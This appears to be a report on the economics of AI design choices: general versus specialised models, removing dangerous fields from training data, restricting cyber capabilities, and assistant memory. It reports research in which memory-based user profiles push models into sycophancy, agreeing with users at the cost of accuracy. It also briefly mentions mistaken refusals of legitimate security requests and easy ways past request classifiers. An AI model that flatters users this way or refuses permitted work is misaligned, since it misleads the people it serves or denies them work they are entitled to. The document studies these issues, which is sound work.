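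### Fixed costs and running costs

Suppose a developer pays $100 million to train a general model, which then costs 5 cents a task to run. A specialised model costs $2 million to train and a quarter of a cent a task to run, but it does only one kind of work. For k kinds of work and N tasks in total, the developer's costs are:

General: $100 million + $0.05 × N

Specialised: $2 million × k + $0.0025 × N

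| | 1 billion tasks in total | 100 billion tasks in total |
|---|---|---|
| 10 kinds of work | General $150 million, specialised $22.5 million | General $5.1 billion, specialised $270 million |
| 1,000 kinds of work | General $150 million, specialised $2.0 billion | General $5.1 billion, specialised $2.25 billion |

The general model is cheaper only when there are a thousand kinds of work averaging a million tasks each. The specialised models are cheaper when there are fewer kinds of work, or far more tasks of each kind.

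Once somebody has trained the general model, that money is spent, and a new specialised model has to pay for itself through lower running costs. If it costs F to make, and the general and specialised models cost g and s per task to run, it breaks even after

n = F / (g − s)

tasks. With the figures above, that is about 42 million tasks. But few developers start from nothing. They can take a small model that already exists and *fine-tune* it, which means training it further on examples of one kind of work. If collecting the examples, tuning the model and testing it cost $20,000, the break-even point falls to about 421,000 tasks. The building firm, with 500 invoices a month, would save $24 a month and need 70 years to recover the money. A bookkeeping software company that processes 500,000 invoices a month for its customers would recover it in less than a month.

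Small differences in quality can outweigh these savings. If each extra mistake costs $10 to fix, the specialised model loses its whole cost advantage once it makes one more mistake than the general model in every 210 invoices. If it makes fewer mistakes because its developer has fitted it closely to the work, it may be worth having even at quite low volumes.

### What each kind of system does better

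Carlsmith lists benefits of both general and specialised systems. Designers can optimise a specialised system more heavily for its function, which is why the camera, speakers and flashlight in an iPhone are all worse than the best separate ones. Developers will probably also be able to shape an AI system for one task far more thoroughly than an employer can shape a person.

On the other side, several specialised systems can be less efficient to create and store than one general system, just as five separate devices are less convenient to carry than one iPhone. Specialised systems may also adapt badly to change, and a factory owner doesn't want to buy new robots whenever she redesigns the product. They are also harder to coordinate, so one personal assistant is more useful than four who separately handle email, scheduling, travel and research. Coordination problems add up with each handover.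 If a job passes through five systems and 3% of the handovers lose a detail that matters, about 11% of jobs go wrong.

Carlsmith also observes that employers value some people, such as chief executives and flexible assistants, for their broad skills. He treats this as only suggestive, because farmers have broad skills too and nobody automated agriculture by building a robot farmer.

His most important argument for generality is that many jobs, such as designing a good railway system, have too few training examples. A general model that has learned about engineering, geography and budgets from other sources can apply that knowledge to the railway. This transfer matters more than sharing the cost of training across tasks, because without it the developer might have no product to sell.

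The cost formulas also assume that the developer knows in advance which kinds of work customers will want. The office manager doesn't know in January that she will have a question about parental leave in June. She asks it once, so no developer could recover even $20,000 spent on tuning a model to answer it. A general model handles many such requests at almost no extra cost.

### Drexler's case for services

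Eric Drexler made the best-known case for specialised systems in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He argued that people want AI to perform tasks, and that developers can supply each task, such as translating a document or designing a circuit, as a separate service with a limited aim, time and resources. Research and development also consists of tasks, so services could gradually automate the work of improving AI. A complete collection of services would be as general as anyone could want, although no single system in it would need to be general.

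Drexler's answer to unforeseen requests was that the collection would include the service of developing new services, so the existing services would build whatever was missing. How well this works depends on the fixed cost, F. If automation reduces the cost of a new specialised model from $20,000 to $20, the model breaks even after 421 tasks. Most recurring work in a medium-sized company would then justify one, but a question that comes up once a year would not.

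Drexler's report came out shortly before large language models made it easy to get thousands of services from one system. Developers now usually train the general model first and derive the services from it, often just by writing instructions. Customers buy bounded services, as Drexler expected, but so far it has been more economical to produce them with a general model. His claim that specialised systems could suffice may still be true, but to succeed commercially they would have to be cheap enough to displace a general model that developers have already paid for.

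### The case for small models

Belcak and colleagues (2025), in *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*, argue that they often are. They define a small model as one that runs on an ordinary consumer device fast enough to serve one user's agent. In 2025 this meant most models with fewer than 10 billion *parameters*, or weights. They estimate that a model with 7 billion parameters is 10 to 30 times cheaper to serve than one with 70 to 175 billion.

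Belcak and colleagues' main argument is that an agent uses very little of a general model's range. The scaffold repeatedly prompts the model with detailed instructions for the same few tasks, such as extracting a date or filling in a form for another program. A small model trained on one output format may even be more dependable at these tasks than a large one that can produce several and occasionally uses the wrong one. The researchers propose that companies log the agent's calls to the large model, group similar ones, and use them to fine-tune a small model for each group, for which 10,000 to 100,000 examples are usually enough.

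To support this, they cite benchmark results from the developers of small models. Microsoft's Phi-2, with 2.7 billion parameters, matched 30-billion-parameter models on common-sense reasoning and programming while running about 15 times faster. Salesforce's xLAM-2-8B beat GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 at calling software tools. These results show that a small model can be good enough for a well-defined job, but they are weaker evidence that general models are dispensable. Some of the comparisons are with older models, such as SmolLM2's with 70-billion-parameter models from two years earlier, which it matched. Other results depend on a large model. The small DeepSeek models on the list were trained on answers generated by the much larger DeepSeek-R1, so their development also relied on someone paying to build DeepSeek-R1.

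Belcak and colleagues also examined three open-source agents and estimated what share of their calls to a large general model a small specialised one could handle reliably. They estimated 40% for Open Operator, which automates workflows, 60% for MetaGPT, which imitates a software company, and 70% for Cradle, which operates programs through their screens. These are judgements based on reading how the agents work, and they were not tested by replacing the models. The general model would still handle the remaining 30% to 60% of calls, including those for planning, debugging and recovery from unexpected errors.

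A group of calls can make up very different shares of total calls and of the bill. If every call to a large model costs the same and a small model is 20 times cheaper, moving 60% of calls to the small model cuts the bill by 57%. If those calls are short and make up only 30% of the bill, the saving is 28.5%.

Belcak and colleagues raise two objections to their own argument. The more common one is that a large model will always understand language better than a small one of the same generation, even on a narrow task. They reply that fine-tuning the small model, or letting it reason for longer, can bring it up to the standard the task requires. That is a good answer for routine work, where a customer gains nothing from a model that is better than necessary.

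The other objection is about economies of scale, and Belcak and colleagues concede that it is unresolved. A provider of one general model can keep its chips busy with requests from thousands of customers, whereas a chip reserved for one specialised model may stand idle much of the day. If the small model is 20 times cheaper per task on a fully used chip, but its chip is busy only 5% of the time, the advantage is gone. Companies that run their own models must also hire people to maintain them. Belcak and colleagues expect better scheduling software to reduce the idle time by letting many small models share the same chips.

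Their correspondence address is at NVIDIA, which develops some of the small models they recommend. But *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems*, a 2025 survey of the research, also makes small models the default for most agents. It reserves large models for the hardest cases, including complex reasoning, judgements that affect safety, and work that draws together very long documents. On this view too, a company needs access to a general model even if it seldom uses it.

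### What companies chose in 2025

The teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed in 2025 mostly did the opposite of what Belcak and colleagues recommend. In 17 of the 20 case studies, the agent ran on a proprietary model, usually among the most capable on the market. In 14, the team used models without tuning their weights. Two teams said the general model already met their requirements.

Running costs mattered little to these teams, who found the model's price negligible compared with the pay of the experts whose time it saved, such as doctors and senior engineers. The same is true in the bookkeeping example. If the manager spends two minutes checking each invoice and her time costs $30 an hour, each check costs $1, so saving 4.75 cents per invoice on the model makes little difference.

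The break-even formula leaves out another drawback of tuning. When a provider releases a better general model, a team that relies on instructions can often switch to it, but a team that has tuned an older model must pay to tune again. This makes F a recurring cost, which a company with millions of tasks can easily absorb but which removes any reason to specialise for a company with a few thousand.

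The exceptions occurred roughly where the formula predicts. Three teams used open models, whose weights anyone can download, because their volume of use made a proprietary model too expensive or because regulations prevented them from sharing sensitive data. One of these teams tuned a model for infrastructure maintenance and ran it on chips the company already owned. Speed was another reason to specialise. Three of the four teams with a strict limit on response time tuned their models. In total, five teams fine-tuned models on examples, three of them only for selected clients. Four of the five also used an untuned general model.

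In the survey, 59% of deployed systems combined several models. This is weak support for Drexler, because the figure represents only 13 of 22 responses and the combined models were not necessarily specialised. In the interviews, half the teams combined models. One sent simple subtasks to a smaller model to save money. Others paired a language model with a speech system, or a general reasoning model with one for chemistry. Another kept an old model running only because its agent broke when the team installed the new one.

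These choices date from 2025, and volumes have grown since. A company that processed 10,000 tasks a month in its pilot may now process a million, enough to make a specialised model attractive for the most frequent subtasks. The general model would then handle the remaining varied and difficult work, where it is hardest to replace.

### A general model in a narrow product

Most of the systems in the case studies were narrow even though their models were general. The agent that helps clinicians get insurance approval runs on a model that could also write poetry or debug a website, but its developers gave it three steps to follow and access only to what those steps require. The survey suggests that narrowing a model can take little effort. In 52% of the deployed systems, the standing instructions were less than a page of text, at under 500 *tokens* (the word fragments that a language model processes).

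Limiting each AI product to one field does much less harm than limiting the model behind it. If a regulator required every product to serve a single purpose, a developer could still train one general model and sell it inside bookkeeping, legal and travel products, and training would cost the same as before. Customers would lose the convenience of asking one assistant for everything, as well as answers to rare questions that no product covers. If the regulator instead required every *model* to serve a single purpose, the developer could also no longer spread the cost of training one model across many products, and what a model learned from one kind of task could no longer improve its work on others.

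Many companies choose to narrow their products because a system that does one thing is easier to test. A bookkeeping firm can check its assistant on a few thousand old invoices, but it has no comparable way to check an assistant that answers any question a customer might ask. But there is also plenty of demand for general products such as chatbots, which accept almost any request and were still more widespread than agents in McKinsey's 2026 survey.

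A narrow product is also easy to widen. Its developer can change the instructions and connect more tools in an afternoon, because the model already has the wider abilities. A developer that restrained itself by keeping its products narrow would give up little, but a rival could easily abandon the same restraint.

### Removing one field from the training data

A developer may be happy for a model to be general except in one dangerous field. The loss from withholding the model's abilities in that field is the value of the work customers would have done with them, plus any damage to the model's performance elsewhere, minus whatever customers can recover with a workaround. Experiments so far have mostly measured the damage to performance elsewhere.

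In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to produce models that knew little about biology relevant to weapons. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text from which they had filtered the relevant documents. The filter used a list of 6,178 technical terms. Its stricter form discarded every document that contained at least two of them, which removed about 8% of the total. Its milder form ran those documents through a small classifier and kept any classified as harmless. They trained four filtered models, using different combinations of the two forms.

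| Share of correct answers | Unfiltered model | Four filtered models |
|---|---|---|
| Questions related to biological threats, multiple choice | 43.0% | 34.0–36.8% |
| The same field, scoring each answer separately | 36.3% | 24.4–26.8% |
| MMLU, a test of 57 academic and professional subjects | 44.9% | 43.2–44.8% |
| Average of four general tests, including MMLU | 56.1% | 55.5–57.9% |

The scores in the second row are close to what guessing would produce. On the general tests, only one of the four filtered models did worse on average than the unfiltered one, by about half a point. The other three did slightly better, which may be due to chance or to the changed mixture of text. Filtering also took little computation, adding at most 0.83% to the total for training. If that proportion held for a model that costs $100 million to train, filtering would cost less than $1 million.

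General tests can miss a loss that affects only a few customers. The filter's list of terms included "inactivated vaccine" and "bioinformatics", and only 44% of the documents it flagged in one labelled set belonged to the dangerous field. A company that develops vaccines might find the strictly filtered model much less useful, even though the average score across all subjects barely changed. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that removing so much text may affect a model in ways that standard tests miss, and they expect better classifiers to reduce the problem.

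Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens from training data instead of whole documents. Discarding a document because of two sentences wastes the rest of it, but if the document is kept, a model can learn from even a short passage. GPT-2, an early language model, picked up basic French from scattered phrases in English web pages. In one version of the filter, the unwanted tokens stayed in the model's input but it wasn't trained to predict them. In another, a placeholder replaced them.

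Researchers chose medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous field and tried to remove medical knowledge from language models while keeping knowledge of biology. For the same loss of medical ability, filtering individual tokens from the training data damaged biology less than filtering whole documents. In the largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, replacing the medical tokens had the same effect on medical text as cutting training computation by a factor of more than 7,000, compared with about 30 for document filtering. The models trained on token-filtered data scored around chance on two medical exams, with no noticeable decline in biology, other sciences or non-scientific subjects.

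So removing one field can do little damage to a model's abilities in others, even when the fields overlap. But the developer also loses the customers who wanted the removed knowledge. A model without medical knowledge would lose hospitals, insurers and people with health questions, however well it did at physics. Knowledge that is useful mainly for building weapons has few legitimate buyers, so removing it loses little revenue. Removing the virology that vaccine developers need loses more, and better filtering cannot change that, because these customers want the same knowledge that the developer wants to remove.

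Supplying the missing material when the model needs it could recover some of this loss. The filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues answered questions well when given a research abstract that contained the answer. This is a weakness in a model that anyone can download and modify. But a developer that keeps control of its model could give only verified researchers access to a database of the missing material, as O'Brien and colleagues suggest. The vaccine company would then lose less, although reading one abstract to answer one question is much easier than doing research in a field the model never learned.

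All these models were far smaller and weaker than commercial ones. Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as their models grew, which is encouraging. But a much more capable model may be able to infer the missing facts from what it knows about related subjects, and neither experiment could test that.

### Restricting access to one skill

Filtering suits some fields better than others. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works for precise knowledge from a small part of the training data, and they cite other experiments in which it failed to make models reliably less toxic. Hacking is difficult to filter because a programmer fixing security flaws needs much of the same skill as an attacker, and both learn it from ordinary code. A developer that removed enough text to prevent attacks might ruin its programming product, which is among the most valuable things it sells.

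A developer can instead leave the skill in the model and restrict who may use it. OpenAI did this with GPT-6 Astra. In September 2026, Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber capabilities. Other customers could use Astra for other work, but it would refuse their advanced cyber requests.

Such a restriction concentrates the loss on a few customers. Suppose 2% of a developer's customers need advanced cyber functions and each spends ten times as much as an ordinary customer, so that together they provide about 17% of revenue. If the developer grants access to customers who account for half of that spending, it risks losing at most 8.5% of its revenue, and less if some of the excluded customers stay for the other functions. The remaining loss comes from mistaken refusals, such as when a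 company asks for help testing the security of its own website.

Restricting access is less secure than filtering the training data because the skill is still in the model. Rathi and Radford note that people keep finding easy ways to get past the classifiers that screen requests. Restricted access is also much easier to reverse. If a rival begins to offer the same functions to everyone, a developer can lift its restriction in a day, whereas a developer that filtered its training data would have to train the model again. O'Brien and colleagues found that even 300 million tokens of further training on the filtered subject did not fully restore what the model would otherwise have learned.

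## Memory: keeping information between tasks

An assistant without memory needs a new briefing in every session. Suppose the office manager at the building firm opens ten sessions a day and spends the first six minutes of each explaining the firm's accounts, its current projects and what she has already tried. That takes an hour a day. If she keeps these facts in a project file that the assistant loads each time, she may need only one minute per session to explain what is new. Updating the file might take another five minutes a day, so she would save 45 minutes.

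A system that remembered everything on its own would also spare the manager the five minutes a day she spends maintaining the file, so it would save her 50 minutes. But without such a system she would lose only those five minutes, because she could use the file instead. The pressure to build more elaborate memory therefore depends on how much useful information a simple file fails to capture.

### Where a system can keep information

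The simplest store is the *context*, the text a language model processes to produce its next reply. It contains the user's instructions, any documents the user attached and the conversation so far, word for word. The user can read nearly all of it, although the developer may hide its standing instructions. A new session starts with an empty context. Long contexts are expensive because the model has to process all the text for each reply. If the context grows too long, a scaffold such as Claude Code replaces the older part with a summary, which loses some details.

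A scaffold can also save notes, past conversations or lists of facts in files outside the model. In a later session, it searches the files and copies passages that seem relevant into the context. One common method, *embedding retrieval*, converts each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings have similar numbers. It then converts the new request in the same way and selects the passages whose numbers are closest. Anyone with access to the files can read, correct or delete them. Storage costs almost nothing, but the searches and the added text use some computation, and a search can miss a relevant passage.

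A *user profile* is a short list of statements about a person, for example that she is vegetarian or owns a coffee shop. Software extracts the statements from her conversations. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that assistants increasingly insert the profile directly into the model's standing instructions for each new conversation. The user can usually read and delete the statements, but the developer stores them, and its software determines what is recorded. A profile costs little to process because it is short, but the model receives it even in conversations where it is irrelevant.

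Continual learning stores information in the model's weights rather than in text that can be looked up. Developers now keep the weights fixed while customers use the model. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* describes the main technical obstacle, *catastrophic forgetting*, in which learning something new changes the weights and overwrites what the network learned before. Researchers have known about this for more than 35 years. Even if they solve it, nobody could read the weights to see what the building firm has taught the model. To delete one lesson, the developer might have to restore an older copy of the weights and lose every later lesson too. Training also takes computation, and each customer would need its own weights, or at least its own addition to a shared set, which brings back the expense of running many specialised models.

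### What customers gain

Besides shortening briefings, memory saves customers from repeating corrections, such as the one about crane hire. Suppose the firm has 100 conventions like that, each comes up once a month, and each correction takes two minutes. Without memory, the manager spends 200 minutes a month on corrections, but with it she spends almost none after the first month. The saving is larger if she would have overlooked some of the mistakes.

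Memory also helps with projects that last for months. If an assistant works out in May that the bank's export file leaves out foreign payments, a one-sentence note can prevent it from repeating the investigation in October. This benefit grows as systems become able to complete longer tasks, since those produce more discoveries worth keeping.

Notes work well for all these examples because each piece of information fits in a sentence. They work less well for skills that people can't fully describe. The manager may know how to word a payment reminder to a touchy client but be unable to write a rule that would let someone else do it.

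### Patel's case for continual learning

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks that such skills account for most of what makes employees useful. In a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, he described spending perhaps more than a hundred hours trying to get language models to help with his show. He rated them 5 out of 10 at making transcripts more readable, picking clips and co-writing essays, but he was more bothered that they didn't improve. His human editors had become very good by noticing many small things about what he and his audience liked. A model could pick up some of his taste after he rewrote a few of its paragraphs, but it lost what it had learned when the session ended.

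Patel thinks that prompts and summaries have the same limitation as teaching the saxophone through written instructions alone. Each student makes one attempt, and at the first mistake the teacher sends her away and writes instructions for the next student. Nobody learns to play, however much the teacher improves the instructions. Claude Code would often undo a hard-won improvement from earlier in a session because the summary had left out the reason for it.

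Patel estimated that if AI progress stopped at that point, less than 25% of white-collar employment would go away. Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, had told him to expect white-collar tasks to be automated within five years even in that case, because data on each job is easy to collect. Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as easily as a human in any white-collar work. He expected the value of AI to jump once this happened, since copies of one model could pool what they had learned in different jobs.

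A co-author of *AI 2027* replied that he would give even odds for the end of 2028. He expects AI to automate much of AI research before then, which would bring new learning methods sooner. His forecast is shorter, but he accepts that continual learning matters.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, disputed more of the argument. He suggested that people learn on the job mostly by noticing what went well or badly and adjusting, which resembles reinforcement learning. Current models are worse at judging their own work and need more examples, but he considers these differences of degree, and both are shrinking. He thought that ordinary fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would probably solve Patel's podcasting problems, and that no company had yet made this into an easy-to-use product. He also argued that for most useful tasks, AI was held back by something other than learning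 on the job. In software, for example, models in mid-2025 couldn't match what a human achieved in three hours, typically because they were poor agents or got confused.

Greenblatt's last point matters most for demand, but it has weakened since he wrote. METR's estimates of the length of tasks models can complete have since risen well past three hours. As models get better at the work itself, their inability to learn how a particular firm works accounts for more of the remaining gap between them and an experienced employee.

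Some people in the AI industry have confidently predicted a quick solution. Transformer reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in August 2025 that continual learning might be less difficult than it seems, and that his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" in Sequoia Capital's podcast episode *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, which is about the company the two men founded to build agents that learn continuously. All three work for companies that would profit from a solution.

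Patel expected slower progress. In December 2025, he predicted on the Dwarkesh Podcast website that developers would release something they called continual learning within a year, but that human-level continual learning might take another five to ten years. *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), a forum copy of the essay, says that developers pay a supply chain of companies to build environments in which models practise using web browsers and Excel. It argues that this would be pointless if models could soon learn such things on the job.

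Events in 2026 have so far fitted Patel's forecast better. In a paper from March, Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik still found that models stop learning once developers deploy them and that engineers have to retrain them when conditions change, according to The Indian Express' *Why AI systems don't learn on their own*. OpenAI's big memory upgrade in June improved ChatGPT's written summary of each user.

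### Experiments with and without memory

Experiments can partly answer whether notes are enough. *When Does Memory Help?* (Mishra and Mishra, 2026) presents tasks in customer support, IT operations and personal assistance that an agent can complete only if it has kept a fact from an earlier session. For instance, a customer and the agent agree on a partial refund, but the customer asks the agent not to pay it yet. In a later session, the agent has to pay the right amount, which is not in the new request or in the systems it can search.

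The agent never succeeded at these tasks without memory, but with memory it completed 55% to 100% of the easiest ones, depending on the field and the type of memory. It failed without memory because of how the experiment was designed, so the results don't show how often real work depends on earlier sessions. They are more useful for comparing types of memory. In the hardest tasks, the customer changed a fact in a later session, and the agent needed the latest version.

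| Type of memory | Success with changed facts, across three fields | Cost per session, easiest customer support tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | $0.00046 |
| Full transcripts of earlier sessions | 95–100% | $0.00126 |
| Embedding retrieval | 35–70% | $0.00073 |
| Summary rewritten after each session | 70–100% | $0.00095 |
| List of facts, with old values overwritten | 75–100% | $0.00066 |
| List of facts plus embedding retrieval | 50–80% | $0.00111 |

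Retrieval did badly because it supplied old and new facts together without showing which were newer. Adding retrieval to the list of facts produced worse results than the list alone. In 55 of the retrieval tests with changed facts, the latest value was in the agent's context, but the agent acted on it in only 30 of them. The main results come from GPT-4.1 mini, a small model, and retrieval's success varied widely when Mishra and Mishra tried other models.

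All these costs are tiny compared with the cost of a person's time. Full transcripts added $0.0008 per session, while the manager's six-minute briefing costs $3 at $30 an hour. But transcripts become expensive as they accumulate. *Beyond the Context Window* (2026) found that rereading the whole history gave more accurate recall on most tests than storing extracted facts did, but that storing facts became cheaper after about ten interactions.

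Patel cares about agents becoming more skilled through memory, which is harder to show. In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) let agents practise household tasks, online shopping and science experiments in simulated environments over ten rounds, then tested them on new tasks. The model's weights stayed fixed. Some agents kept full records of their attempts, some kept general rules inferred from those records, and some kept both. Another group kept the records, wrote new guidance for each task when it seemed useful, and discarded that guidance afterwards. The table shows success rates averaged across the three environments.

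| | Llama 4 Scout | Qwen3-Coder-Next | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 24% | 45% | 53% |
| Records | 36% | 60% | 65% |
| Inferred rules | 33% | 52% | 62% |
| Records and rules | 25% | 55% | 68% |
| Records, with temporary guidance | 44% | 68% | 68% |

Experience helped, even when stored as text. But with Llama 4 Scout, keeping both records and rules removed almost all of the gain. ExpeL, an older method that stores general rules, reduced that model's success in the household tasks from 29% to 7%.

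Wang and colleagues suggest that mistaken rules reproduce themselves. Suppose the bookkeeping assistant sees three crane invoices from one supplier, infers that everything from this supplier is a site cost, and then books the supplier's first-aid course as one. When it next reviews its records, the wrong entry looks like further evidence for the rule. Deleting the rule doesn't help, because the assistant can infer it again from the entry. Wang and colleagues found links between earlier and later rules that fit this explanation but don't prove it.

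Other experiments found little or no benefit. In *Persistent Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Inference* (2026), cooperating models answered questions with and without access to their earlier reasoning. Access raised accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.1 to 4.6, so the effect may be zero. *LiveMACE* (2026), which tested agents in changing markets, found that the same memory software worked very differently with different models. Gemini built the largest store of notes, and the notes were good, but it used them least effectively.

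The most practical tests concern the notes that programmers write for coding agents, in files with names such as AGENTS.md. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four coding agents on real software tasks with and without these files. Files written by programmers raised the success rate by 2.4% and files written by AI lowered it slightly, but both changes were within the range of chance. Both kinds led the agents to explore and test more, and AI-written files raised costs by 20% to 23%. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) also found no measurable effect on correctness in 288 runs of Claude Code and Codex. The agents failed because they implemented features badly, which a file of facts about the project would not have fixed.

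These results are compatible with the large gains that Mishra and Mishra found, because memory is valuable when the information is unavailable elsewhere. A coding agent can discover most of what is in a notes file by reading the code, but a support agent can't work out what refund was agreed last week. The coding tests also measured only whether the program worked. Gloaguen and colleagues found that agents followed the files' instructions well, and recommend using such files for unusual conventions, which would include the building firm's rule about crane hire.

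### How memory can distort answers

Remembering a user also creates a risk that the assistant will bring up irrelevant facts or tell her what she wants to hear. Pulipaka and colleagues gave 18 models user profiles followed by questions. In 200 cases, the profile contained facts from an unrelated part of the user's life, and these distorted the median model's answer 53% of the time. Another 200 cases tested *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with a user at the expense of accuracy. In these cases, the question had an objective answer and the profile recorded the user's beliefs or identity. The median failure rate was 97%.

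Ordinary users will see far lower rates, because the team searched for combinations of profiles and questions that made models fail. Other studies find the same tendency under less selective conditions. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) reports more sycophancy from models with memory systems than from models that reread the plain chat history, and traces much of the increase to the step that extracts memories. This may be because a short statement of what the user believes leaves out the discussion around it. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) also links user profiles to more agreement, though Llama 4 Scout was an exception, possibly because it was bad at building profiles.

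Customers may not punish developers for this problem. Customers complain about a wrong refund, but a user who is told that her business plan is excellent may enjoy the conversation and come back.

### Memory in the main assistants

OpenAI began testing memory with a small group of ChatGPT users in February 2024. Users could ask the assistant to remember something or let it pick up details itself (OpenAI, *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, 2024). By September 2024, memory was available to free, Plus, Team and Enterprise users. In April 2025, ChatGPT also began to draw on all of a paying user's past conversations, and in June 2025 free users got a version limited to recent ones. Pulipaka and colleagues note that Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude now also keep memories between sessions.

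OpenAI began releasing the newest version of ChatGPT's memory, which it calls "dreaming", to paying users in the United States on 4 June 2026. According to Gangwar (2026), in *ChatGPT is getting better at remembering everything about you*, it revises memories over time to keep them relevant. Bonifacic (2026), in *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier*, expected free users to notice the biggest improvement. The software now selects what to keep automatically, and it sometimes makes wrong inferences. Heute's *So findest du heraus, was ChatGPT über dich weiß* gives the example of someone who looks up repair instructions for a week, after which ChatGPT treats them as a keen handyman.

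ChatGPT users can switch memory off, correct entries or open a temporary chat that creates no memories. To delete something completely, a user has to delete both the memory and the conversation it came from, according to Exame's *Como ver o que o ChatGPT lembra sobre você* (2026). OpenAI warns that switching memory off leaves past chats in place, so ChatGPT may form new memories from them if the user switches memory back on.

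TechRadar's *Free ChatGPT users can finally stop re-explaining themselves in every session* reports that the 2025 version of memory updated automatically for most users who had it enabled, while free users in nearly all of Europe had to opt in. These defaults make it hard to infer demand from use. Kosmo's *Neue Memory-Funktion* cites OpenAI's figure of about 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users in late September 2026, but that includes people who have switched memory off or never noticed it. The share of European free users who opted in would be much better evidence. Programmers' notes files are a clearer sign of demand, because somebody had to decide to add each one. Gloaguen and colleagues cite a count of more than 60,000 public code projects that contain them.

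### The developer's interest in keeping customers

Memory can discourage customers from switching to a rival, which gives developers a reason to supply it even where customers would do as well without it. "The more you use ChatGPT, the more useful it becomes," OpenAI told users in 2025. A rival's assistant starts without that history. Suppose a firm's manager would need five hours to teach a new assistant what the old one has stored. At $30 an hour, switching costs the firm $150. A rival product worth $10 a month more would take 15 months to repay this, so the firm may stay with the worse product.

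If a developer earns a margin of m dollars a month from each customer, and a share c of customers leaves each month, a new customer is worth m/c on average. With a margin of $10 and 5% leaving, a customer is worth $200. If built-in memory costs the developer $1 a month per customer and reduces the share who leave to 4%, the customer is worth $9/0.04, or $225. The developer gains this extra $25 even if a file on the customer's own computer would have saved her just as much time, in which case she would lose nothing if the developer withheld built-in memory.

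These departure rates are only an illustration. Memories stored as text are fairly easy to move, since a user can ask ChatGPT what it remembers about her and paste the answer into another assistant. Rivals have a strong incentive to make this easy. She may still lose details that ChatGPT would have found in her old chats but left out of its answer. Lessons stored in a model's weights would be far harder to move. Developers may therefore earn more from continual learning than from readable notes, even where both serve customers equally well.

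Stored conversations can also help improve the product. OpenAI says it may use ChatGPT content, including memories, to train its models unless the user opts out, though it excludes business customers' data by default.

### How much value narrower forms keep

Developers could limit memory to one project, let it expire, or keep it in notes that customers can read and edit. The manager's ten daily sessions can be used to estimate roughly how much time the first two limits would take her. If two sessions a day each need three minutes of explanation about another project, limiting memory to one project would take her six minutes a day. If memories expire after 30 days and each of her five projects needs a fresh six-minute briefing once a month, expiry would take her 30 minutes a month.

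| Form of memory | Minutes saved per day |
|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 50 |
| Expires after 30 days | 49 |
| Readable notes that she maintains | 45 |
| Limited to one project | 44 |

Most of the value in this example remains under all three limits, because the same information comes up many times a day within the same project.

Limiting memory to one project keeps facts about one part of a person's life from distorting answers about another, unless she mixes the two in the same project. In 2024, OpenAI planned a similar limit, with separate memories for custom versions of ChatGPT, and warned that users might have to repeat themselves. The limit would be a bigger drawback for a personal assistant that handles travel, health and family appointments together, since much of the assistant's value comes from connecting them.

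Expiry suits information that goes out of date, such as a customer's address, but it is bad for rare events. If the crane supplier sends an invoice only once a quarter, a correction that expires after 30 days is useless. Mishra and Mishra's results suggest that overwriting old facts would serve the firm better than deleting them on a fixed date. The agents that discarded their guidance after each task did at least as well on average as those that stored rules, and they made the fewest calls to the model of any memory design tested. Letting general conclusions expire may therefore do no harm. But those agents kept their records indefinitely, so the result doesn't support deleting everything.

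Readable notes take a few minutes of upkeep and let the customer correct mistakes and switch suppliers. The upkeep may also improve results, since coding agents did better with files written by programmers than with files written by AI. However, once a store grows to thousands of entries, nobody will read through it.

Notes also leave the model's weights unchanged. Carlsmith points out that it is easier to prevent a system from gaining unwanted capabilities if its weights stay fixed, and that what a system will become able to do may be hard to predict if it learns while it works. A developer that tests a model before release knows less about the model once it has learned from a thousand customers. Notes can change a system's behaviour too, but clearing them restores the model the developer tested.

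Withholding continual learning reduces a model's value most where customers need skills they can't write down, as with Patel's editors. A developer could recover part of that value by updating the model in batches. The *AI 2027* author who replied to Patel expects an intermediate stage in which developers fine-tune their models every week, and later every day, on data from real work. Developers could test each version before releasing it. A week's delay would make no difference to an assistant that handles one crane invoice a month, but Patel would notice it every day because he corrects drafts paragraph by paragraph.

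## How the components depend on one another

An assistant that can do the whole month-end close is worth more to the building firm if it can work through the night without waiting for someone to approve each step. The value the firm loses by using the best substitute without autonomy therefore depends on how long a task the assistant can complete. Other pairs of components also interact, so we can't estimate the value of each component separately and add up the results.

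### A worked example with two components

Suppose that an assistant's value to a customer depends on autonomy and horizon as follows. The numbers are invented.

| | Short tasks only | Long tasks too |
|---|---|---|
| Needs approval for each step | 10 | 13 |
| Works without approval | 12 | 30 |

Autonomy adds 2 to an assistant that does only short tasks, but 17 to one that also does long tasks. A long horizon adds 3 if the assistant needs approval and 18 if it doesn't. Together they add 20, of which 15 comes only from combining them.

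One way to divide the 20 is to average each component's contribution over the two orders in which a developer could add them. Autonomy adds 2 if it comes first and 17 if it comes second, an average of 9.5. The average for horizon is 10.5. Economists call this average the Shapley value. It is a reasonable way to share credit but a poor guide to decisions, because a developer always starts from one particular box in the table. Requiring approval lowers the value by 2 when the model can do only short tasks, and by 17 when it can do long ones.

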